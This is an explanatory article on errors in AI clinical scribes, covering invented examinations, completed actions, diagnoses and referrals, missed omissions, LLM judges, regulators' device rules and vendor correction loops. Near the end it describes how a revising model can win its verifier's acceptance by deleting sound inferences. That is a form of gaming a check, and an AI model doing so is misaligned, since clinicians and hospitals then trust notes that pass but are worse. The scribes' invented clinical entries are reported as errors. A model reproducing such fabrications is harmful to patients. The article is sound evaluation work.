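Invented identities are easier to classify. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described "a 32-year-old woman". Ordinary inference from the name would have suggested a man. When the audio contains no clue to a patient's name or sex, there is no basis for inferring it, and a blank is the only accurate entry.

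Excluding these findings lowers the share of flagged notes to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to the 24.8% mentioned earlier. The panel upheld no other errors in 37 of the 177 flagged notes. In one note with an invented date, "started yesterday" became "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The panel rated only two of the 44 date findings as highly important.

A clinic with a connected record shouldn't expect a rate of exactly 24.8%. The record might also prevent some medication errors but still leave some of the invented identities. The correction changes which product has the highest rate, although the top two rates are too close to separate with or without it.

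### Events that never happened

In the telephone consultation where the clinician said an examination was impossible, the note described the patient's rash under physical examination. The patient's account may be good evidence of a rash, but it can't show that the clinician saw one. The description would be accurate if it were moved to Subjective and attributed to the patient.

Another note listed a temperature of 13.7°C among the vital signs. The patient had taken their temperature at home and reported 37°C, so the note had both the wrong source and the wrong value. Any reader would notice that 13.7°C is wrong, but 38.7°C would have looked like a fever measured at the clinic.

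All 42 findings in the telephone group were graded critical. They come from only ten consultations, and Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so nobody can calculate how often a telephone visit produces an invented examination.

Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. In one scripted consultation, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG) with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. A clinician may reasonably infer from a patient's symptoms that they need an ECG, but not that someone has done one. The next doctor might assume that someone had checked the result and found nothing wrong.

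In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. The conversation supports at most one. Someone who relied on the note could give the patient both drugs.

A similar error can make it appear that a patient received advice. A clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had advised the patient about them during the visit. The question suggests, if anything, that the clinician hadn't yet given this advice, but a judge might accept the entry because doctors often give it and the transcript mentions the subject.

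### Reversals and retractions

The note that listed swelling and redness of the knees as "denied" contradicted both the patient's account and the examination, so there was no gap in the evidence for inference to fill. Redness and swelling can also point to an infected joint or gout, and the false denial removed the findings that would lead a later reader to consider those conditions.

In one error from the audit, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb and wrist still, then immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note included "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues couldn't fit this error into any category from earlier research on scribes. All 11 findings come from one consultation, in notes from two products, so they show that the error can happen but not how often it happens.

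A judge could miss this error even under a strict rule, because the transcript contains the words "thumb spica". The five steps in *Beyond Literal Summarization* have the judge stop as soon as it finds a direct mention. If the list of facts included the first proposal but not the retraction, the judge would mark the claim as supported without considering an inference. The same could happen with the ECG and the two antibiotics, since the clinician mentioned all of them. A judge has to check whether the subject came up, what people finally decided, and whether they had done it yet.

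### What doctors found in sentences and in their own notes

Pimenta and colleagues at Tortus AI showed where serious hallucinations tend to appear by studying 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes. They used each of 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps to write notes for 25 consultations from the same British collection that Fox and colleagues used. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

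They found 191 hallucinated sentences, the 1.47% mentioned earlier. Of these, 84 (44%) were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. The study produced 450 notes, so at most 84 of them (19%) contained a major hallucination. Fabrications made up 43% of all hallucinations and negations 30%. Most of the rest were errors of context, and 10% of all hallucinations involved a claim about what caused something.

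Major hallucinations were most common in the Plan. The paper gives 21% for the Plan, 10.5% for the Assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These percentages match whole numbers of sentences (40, 20 and 10) if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations. In that case, the Plan contained nearly half of the 84 major ones. This isn't surprising, because an invented plan can easily change what happens to a patient. But the doctors had to decide for themselves whether the transcript "evidenced" a sentence, and some may have rejected guideline advice that a judge who allowed inference would accept.

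One of the 18 set-ups also raised the average considerably. When the model broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, it produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, or 28% of the total. Without that set-up, the rate would be about 1.1% of sentences, assuming its notes were of average length. An earlier set-up produced only four major and five minor hallucinations in 25 notes. A hospital therefore can't assume that the 1.47% rate applies to the product it buys, even if the underlying model is the same.

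Neither of those studies involved real patients, but Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate drafts from their own visits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the same day.

| Problem in the draft | Notes | Notes with a severity of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
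|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The survey defined a hallucination as made-up information that was both inaccurate and undiscussed. A correct inference therefore didn't count, and the physician who had seen the patient decided whether an inference was correct. This avoids much of the difficulty with inferred diagnoses, because the treating physician knows whether a diagnosis in the draft matches their own judgement.

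"Accidental inclusion" covered real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as when a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Many of these errors would also count as hallucinations if the term includes claims that the visit contradicts. Between 11.5% and 20.8% of drafts had at least one of the two problems, depending on how often both occurred in the same note.

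Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5 for severity. Errors rated 4 included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician hadn't planned. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained an error this serious.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Most of the volunteers rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and they relied on memory instead of a recording, so they probably missed some errors. They were also early adopters, whose visits or habits may differ from those of other doctors. The vendor's data show that physicians left 143 of 960 drafts unedited, but the study doesn't link the edits to the ratings, so it's unclear whether those drafts contained errors.

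### Errors that start in the transcript

A reference note, which a clinician writes for comparison, is a poor guide to what a scribe has invented. Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, broke notes from eight systems into single facts and compared them with clinicians' notes. The transcripts supported 92% of the facts that appeared only in the systems' notes.

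A reviewer who had only the clinician's note might call 100 facts invented even though the visit supported 92 of them. Some of the other eight could be reasonable inferences rather than hallucinations.

The transcript is a better source, but it can be wrong too. Latif and colleagues inserted errors into transcripts to see how they affected the notes. The systems recovered from 38.6% of the errors, often because people had repeated the information elsewhere. Substitutions, such as a reversed negative or a medical word replaced by one that sounds like it, were more likely to reach the note when nobody had repeated the original information.

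In the sample visit, the doctor mentions ibuprofen twice, and the patient gives the dose and says he takes it for his knee. If the software transcribed the name wrongly once, a model could use the other mention, the dose or the knee problem to correct it. The patient says "Zestril" only once. If the software transcribed it as "Zetia", a cholesterol drug, the only clue would be that he had just called it blood pressure medication. He also mentions penicillin only once, and nothing else in the visit would reveal a mistake.

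In the tests by Anderson and colleagues, about a fifth of the clinically relevant transcription errors reached the note, or roughly 2.7 per visit. A judge that reads the same faulty transcript will miss them, and allowing inference can lead it to accept further errors. If the transcript has the wrong drug, the model may infer the disease that drug treats, and the judge may accept the diagnosis as reasonable. Checking the drug name against the audio or the patient's medication list would remove both the wrong drug and the diagnosis based on it.

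### What a check of the note's claims misses

A hallucination check starts with the claims in a note, so it can't find what the note leaves out. A note for the sample visit containing only "burning epigastric pain for three weeks" would have a hallucination rate of 0%, even though it would be almost useless. Omissions can also make accurate claims misleading, as in the sample note, which lists "Allergic to penicillin" without further detail.

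The third-largest group in the audit consists of diagnoses that doctors stated plainly but the notes omitted. One clinician told a patient, "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. All 53 findings came from one product, in both of its note formats, so the format may be the cause. Some other systems make the opposite error and add diagnoses that no doctor stated.

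Omissions outnumber hallucinations in most of the research. Pimenta and colleagues found 286 major omissions, 3.4 times the number of major hallucinations, although only 16.7% of omissions were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. Latif and colleagues report omission rates of 8.5% to 24.0% across their eight systems, and contradiction rates of 6.2% to 7.9%. In three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

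Omissions were only 23.1% of the upheld findings in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The panel's strictness probably explains much of the difference, since the panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but 6.1% of suspected omissions. A model later reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions. It rated the missing fact unimportant in 17 cases and found it elsewhere in the note in ten. A doctor who reads only the medication list might still count some of those ten facts as missing.

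LLM judges are much worse at finding omissions than additions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differed in one place. In 293 pairs, one note was missing a fact, and in another 202, one note had an added or altered fact. They measured how often a judge scored the faulty note lower than the other, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

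Eight versions of a standard judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. Asking the judge to look for omissions didn't solve the problem. With this request, one yes/no judge mostly flagged more notes overall, whether or not they were complete. The share it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3% for incomplete notes and from 8.9% to 31.8% for complete ones.

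This is probably because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This replaces "is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" They tried two versions, one with separate steps and one with a single long prompt that allowed the model to reason.

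| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

Suppose that 154 of 1,000 notes contain an important omission, the share in the audit of commercial scribes. At these rates, both methods would miss most of those notes. The separate steps would find about 38 of them and raise about 23 false alarms, while the single prompt would find about 57 and raise about 52.

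Real notes were harder to check. On 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had upheld no errors, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may be correct, because the panel was strict about what counted as an omission. After Fox and colleagues set a new threshold for the single prompt, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. A hospital would need to set its own threshold using notes from its own scribe.

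Both methods almost always miss an omission when a fact is missing from the place where a reader would look but still appears elsewhere in the note. In 57 of the pairs, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. The separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. This is the least serious kind of omission, since a careful reader can still find the information. But a prescriber who checks the allergy list may miss an allergy that appears only in the last line of the Plan.

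A hospital also can't replace its hallucination check with a check for missing facts. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of transcript facts they contained, the separate steps did worse than any of the eight standard judges at detecting added or altered content (0.66). A note can contain every fact from the visit and still include an invented aspirin allergy.

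## Who should confirm an inference, and how should the note mark it?

Only the doctor who saw the patient can say whether "peptic ulcer disease" was their working diagnosis, so the doctor has to confirm an inferred diagnosis or plan before signing the note. Other sources can confirm other claims. For example, the patient can confirm how much he smoked, and the ordering system can show whether a blood test was ordered.

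The law also limits what software may propose. Regulators treat a product that summarises a visit differently from one that recommends a diagnosis.

### When a scribe becomes a medical device

The TGA, Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, doesn't count a scribe as a medical device if it only turns conversations into written records and adds no clinical content or suggestions that the health professional didn't explicitly state. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or generates clinical conclusions, is likely to be a device. If it is, its supplier must enter it in a national register before selling it, unless it qualifies for an exemption for decision-support software. To qualify, the scribe may only make recommendations to a health professional, can't analyse information from another medical device, and must show how it reached each recommendation.

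Some products may already have crossed this line. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes a 2025 report by the regulator, which noted that users often saw scribes propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified. The regulator warned that suppliers might be breaking the law.

Britain's position is similar. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that summarises a conversation for a clinician to review and correct is not a medical device, as long as its maker doesn't intend it to go beyond what people discussed. It becomes one if it offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses or follow-up, even if the screen carries a warning. A scribe may suggest a clinical code for a condition that someone named, but it may not deduce the code from implicit information.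 The TGA uses almost the same examples.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that US law has separate exclusions for administrative support, electronic patient records and some decision-support software. The decision-support exclusion requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA treats a list of possible diagnoses or next steps as a recommendation, but a single specific diagnosis as a directive, which falls outside the exclusion. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

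One of the FDA's examples is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That condition is close to Abridge's test for a reasonable inference. Inferring diabetes from metformin might meet it, but inferring the ulcer in the sample note wouldn't, because reflux is a plausible alternative. Listing both diagnoses would fit the FDA's guidance better.

The closest example to a scribe in the FDA guidance is software that drafts a report from a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has previously treated functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, but its view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion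 paper on devices that use generative AI and took comments until 19 October, but MedTech Dive reports that the paper isn't new policy.

The table gives the likely status of a scribe designed for each task, based on the written guidance.

| What the scribe is meant to do | Australia | Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the visit for a clinician to review | Not a device | Not a device | Probably administrative support, so not a device |
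| Suggest a diagnosis nobody stated | Device, possibly exempt from registration | Device | Depends on the alternatives and on whether the clinician can review the basis |
| Suggest follow-up nobody mentioned | Device, possibly exempt from registration | Device | Not a device if it offers options and shows their basis |
| Order tests without a clinician's approval | Device | Device | Probably a device, because it replaces the clinician's judgement |

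### A better score and a different legal status

The inference-allowing rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts both the ulcer and the specialist referral. In Australia and Britain, a scribe intended to add such entries would probably count as a medical device. A vendor that tuned its product to this rule could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate but also bring the product under device law.

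The strict entailment rule is closer to these regulators' standard. Under it, a note can say "emesis" for vomiting, which probably doesn't count as new clinical content, but can't add a diagnosis that nobody named. The literal rule is stricter than either regulator seems to require.

A single inferred ulcer diagnosis wouldn't make a scribe a medical device, because device status depends on the product's intended purpose. The MHRA accepts that generative AI sometimes produces unintended output, including hallucinations, and that this doesn't by itself give the product a new purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products to behave consistently with their stated purpose. The TGA also considers technical documentation and how a reasonable user would use the product. A vendor that scores inferred diagnoses as correct output would find it harder to argue that those diagnoses are unintended.

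Someone has to check that an inference belongs in the note, whether or not the software that suggested it is a registered device. A doctor might reject a diagnosis suggested by a registered device, or might already have had in mind one suggested by an unregistered scribe.

In England, much of that responsibility falls on the organisation that adopts the scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells adopters to appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and hazard log, train staff and audit the notes. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. Adopters should also collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. One listed hazard is that the scribe records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis.

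NHS England also asks suppliers to reduce the risk that users will instruct a scribe to suggest diagnoses, especially if it isn't registered as a medical device. A doctor can change what a scribe does by typing "include a differential diagnosis" into a template. In July 2026, NHS England told NHS organisations in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* to check what their product can do and whether it has the right certification.

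### How well do clinicians catch errors?

All these arrangements depend on a clinician reading the draft carefully. The main threat is automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because nothing prompted them.

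Both could happen with the sample note. The doctor might leave "peptic ulcer disease" in place because it sounds right, or forget to add that the man should take the breath test before his first tablet because the Plan already looks complete. The FDA warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. A doctor who has two minutes before the next patient may be under similar pressure, even when the note is routine.

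Research on scribes provides a lot of evidence about errors in drafts and clinicians' edits, but much less about which errors remain after a clinician signs the note. For example, Fox and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) in which physicians used two scribes for 48,349 visits. The trial measured physicians' experience and collected reports of errors through a survey, but did not audit the notes.

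| Study | What the researchers examined | What the results can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Errors that physicians noticed in 356 of their own drafts | Errors the physicians missed |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hedges in 62,811 note sections before and after editing | Whether the draft or the edit matched the visit |
| Lukac and colleagues | Physicians' experience and survey reports of errors | How many errors remained in signed notes |
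| Fox and colleagues | Errors in 565 unedited notes | What a signing clinician would have caught |

The number of signed notes with errors depends heavily on the missing correction rate. Suppose 313 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, the rate in the audit of commercial scribes. If clinicians fully correct 90% of those drafts, about 31 signed notes will still contain an error. If they correct half, about 157 will, and if they correct a quarter, about 235 will. A quarter isn't unreasonably low, because in the five-country comparison by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians working unaided flagged about a quarter as many notes as the automated reviewer did, although some of the automated flags were probably false alarms.

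Edit counts are a poor substitute for this figure. A doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is accurate or because they didn't read it, and may edit one heavily because it contained many errors or because they dislike the scribe's style.

Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in draft notes from visits that clinicians had just conducted, then counting how many remained when the clinicians were ready to sign. They would correct any remaining errors before the notes entered the record. Some of the planted errors should be plausible inferences, with a random half labelled as inferred, to show whether a label makes clinicians check more carefully.

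### Six ways to handle an inference

A scribe can delete an inference, hedge it, label it, link it to the words that support it, ask the clinician about it, or write "not documented". The table applies each option to the inferred ulcer and to the referral that nobody mentioned.

| Option | "Peptic ulcer disease" | "Consider gastroenterology referral and upper endoscopy" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "Epigastric pain" | No entry |
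| Hedge | "Epigastric pain, possible peptic ulcer" | "May need gastroenterology referral" |
| Label | "Peptic ulcer disease (inferred by software, not stated)" | "Software suggestion: consider referral" |
| Link | Links to the ibuprofen and to the doctor's remark about ulcers | No passage to link to |
| Ask | "What is your working diagnosis, if any?" | "Is there a plan if symptoms persist?" |
| "Not documented" | "Diagnosis: not documented" | "Referral: not documented" |

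Deleting the inference guarantees that it won't be mistaken for the doctor's own statement, but a doctor who did suspect an ulcer then has to notice that it's missing from the draft. Deleting the referral has less of a downside, since the doctor gave no sign of having one in mind.

Hedging works for the diagnosis, and it also keeps an outpatient coder from recording an unconfirmed disease. It doesn't work for the invented referral, because a hedge only changes how likely the claim sounds, and "may need referral" still attributes the idea to a doctor who didn't suggest it.

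A label solves that problem for both entries, but only until someone signs the note. If the label stays, later readers will find a signed diagnosis that apparently nobody confirmed. If the software removes it automatically at signing, the inference becomes the doctor's statement whether or not the doctor read it. The software should make the doctor accept, change or remove each labelled inference. It should also use labels sparingly, because a doctor who meets a dozen in every note may start clicking through them.

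A vendor that wants to avoid device rules might also prefer to hide inferences rather than label them. A section headed "software suggestions" looks very much like the "generated insights" that the MHRA regulates, even with a disclaimer, while the same inference in an ordinary Assessment looks like part of a summary. Regulators could still look at what the product does.

Links from a note to its evidence help most when a claim repeats something a person said. Abridge's Linked Evidence feature lets clinicians see the evidence behind each generated summary. For an inference, a link can show the starting facts but not whether the conclusion follows from them. A link from "peptic ulcer disease" to the doctor's explanation that *H. pylori* can cause ulcers might look like proof that the doctor made the diagnosis. The missing link for the referral is more useful, because the doctor can see from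 it that nobody mentioned a referral.

The FDA recommends that decision-support software also show what is unknown, such as missing data. For the ulcer, the software could show that the breath test result is pending and that nobody has examined the stomach lining. Unlike a list of supporting passages, this would give the doctor a reason to doubt the suggestion.

Asking the doctor is the only option that reveals what they think. The wording matters, because "Is this peptic ulcer disease?" invites a quick yes. The clinicians who checked the audit by Fox and colleagues accepted nearly every alleged error they saw, and a doctor might accept a suggested diagnosis just as readily. An open question such as "What is your working diagnosis, if any?" avoids suggesting one.

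Open questions may also have a legal advantage. The MHRA allows a product that isn't a medical device to give reminders about potentially missing data, and the TGA allows checks for empty fields. "Is there a plan if symptoms persist?" probably counts as such a check, whereas "Do you want to refer him for endoscopy?" suggests an investigation. Questions take time, so a scribe should ask them only about diagnoses, orders, doses and allergies.

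"Not documented" suits fields that readers expect to find in every note, such as allergies or vital signs. It suits referrals less well, because a note can't list everything that nobody discussed. In tests by Fatehi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 used an average of 3.44 such placeholders per note, while a small model trained on the dataset's own notes used none. The placeholders raised GPT-4.1's completeness score, although they added no information about the patient.

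A placeholder can also be wrong. If the note for the sample visit had "Allergies: not documented", it would hide the penicillin reaction the patient reported. Fatehi and colleagues' entailment check would still pass it. Their completeness check might miss the error too, because it covers symptoms, findings, diagnoses, medications, procedures and vital signs but has no category for allergies. A judge should accept "not documented" only after searching the transcript for the missing information.

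For the ulcer, the scribe should probably draft "epigastric pain" and ask the doctor an open question beside it. If the doctor answers that they suspect an ulcer, the scribe can add "possible peptic ulcer". If the doctor ignores the question, the note keeps only the symptom. This default matters more than how the question is worded. If doctors ignore half of the questions, a system that keeps unanswered inferences will put half of its inferences into the record unchecked, while one that drops them will put in none.

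The referral should stay out of the Plan unless the doctor asks for it. A product that is allowed to make suggestions could show the referral in a separate panel, along with the guideline behind it. The doctor could then add it to the Plan, and it would then be true that the doctor was considering a referral.

### Abridge's detector and corrector

Some vendors correct the draft before the clinician sees it. Abridge does this with two components. The first is a language model that grades the support for each claim and writes out its reasoning. It was trained on more than 50,000 examples, some from public collections of general hallucinations and others from medical transcripts, records and notes. The second component uses that reasoning, the transcript and the patient's record to correct the claim, delete it or dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

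In the company's example, a patient says he has been taking Prozac for two years, then corrects himself and says it was Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro. A judge that stopped at the first matching word would have accepted Prozac, and might also have accepted the retracted thumb splint in the audit by Fox and colleagues.

Abridge tested its system on more than 10,000 realistic encounters. The test set contained ordinary claims from clinical notes and altered versions that were, to varying degrees, unsupported by the transcripts. The system caught 97% of the unsupported claims, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

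The result is less informative than it looks because the white paper gives no false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged every claim would catch all the unsupported ones. If 50 of the 1,000 claims in a set of notes are unsupported, a detector that catches 97% of them will find 48 or 49, but how useful its flags are depends on how many of the other 950 claims it also flags.

| Supported claims wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of all flags that are false |
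|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 | 16% |
| 5% | About 48 | 49% |
| 20% | 190 | 80% |

False alarms matter more when software acts on the flags. A clinician can ignore a mistaken flag, but a corrector might delete a sound diagnosis before the clinician reads it. The corrector can dismiss a flag, which should prevent some of these deletions, but the white paper doesn't report how often the corrector decides correctly.

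Abridge also built the test itself, and altered claims may be easier to detect than the errors scribes make on their own. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a current general-purpose model would do. Abridge acknowledges that no guardrail is perfect and requires the clinician who saw the patient to review each note.

### Optum's check-and-revise loop

Fatehi and colleagues had a small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, write notes for 250 synthetic dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each note for factual support, completeness and the fit between sections. If a note failed, the small model received a list of the problems and tried again.

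Early versions of the loop let the model rewrite the whole note, and it damaged parts that had already passed. Sometimes the model copied the Plan into the Assessment while adding a missing fact. Telling it to leave good sections alone didn't work well enough, so the final version replaces only the sections with reported problems.

| Drafts allowed, including the first | Small model: notes accepted | GPT-4.1: notes accepted |
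|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 79.2% | Not tested |
| 5 | 83.2% | Not tested |

For the small model, the number of accepted notes rose from 67 to 208. Critical unsupported claims across all 250 notes fell from 26 to 6. But the same verifier guided the revisions and decided which notes to accept. If it wrongly rejects a sound inference, the model can get the note accepted by deleting that inference, which raises the acceptance rate but makes the note worse.

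For outside evidence, Fatehi and colleagues compared the notes with the dataset's reference notes, which the verifier never saw during the revisions. They used ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. Of the 183 notes that went through more than one draft, 176 became more complete according to the verifier, but 165 became less similar to the reference. This is probably because the completeness check rewards listing every fact, while the reference notes are selective. Only 32.4% of the reference notes would have passed.

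When the model was allowed up to three drafts, the notes the verifier accepted were more similar to the references than the ones it rejected (0.518 against 0.456). This suggests that the verifier's decisions reflect more than its own biases. Shared wording is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a note with one wrong dose can match its reference almost perfectly. No clinician judged the results, and Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that acceptance means a note meets their rubric, not that it is clinically correct.

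The loop also takes time. With up to three drafts, the small model took a median of 172 seconds per note, compared with about 61 seconds for GPT-4.1. By then, the doctor might have called in the next patient and would have to review the note later, when they remember the visit less well.

Automatic correction can also make that review harder. If the software deletes an inferred ulcer diagnosis before the doctor opens the draft, a doctor who did suspect an ulcer gets no prompt to restore it. A short list of deleted claims beside the note would prompt the doctor and let the hospital count how often doctors restore claims the software should have kept.
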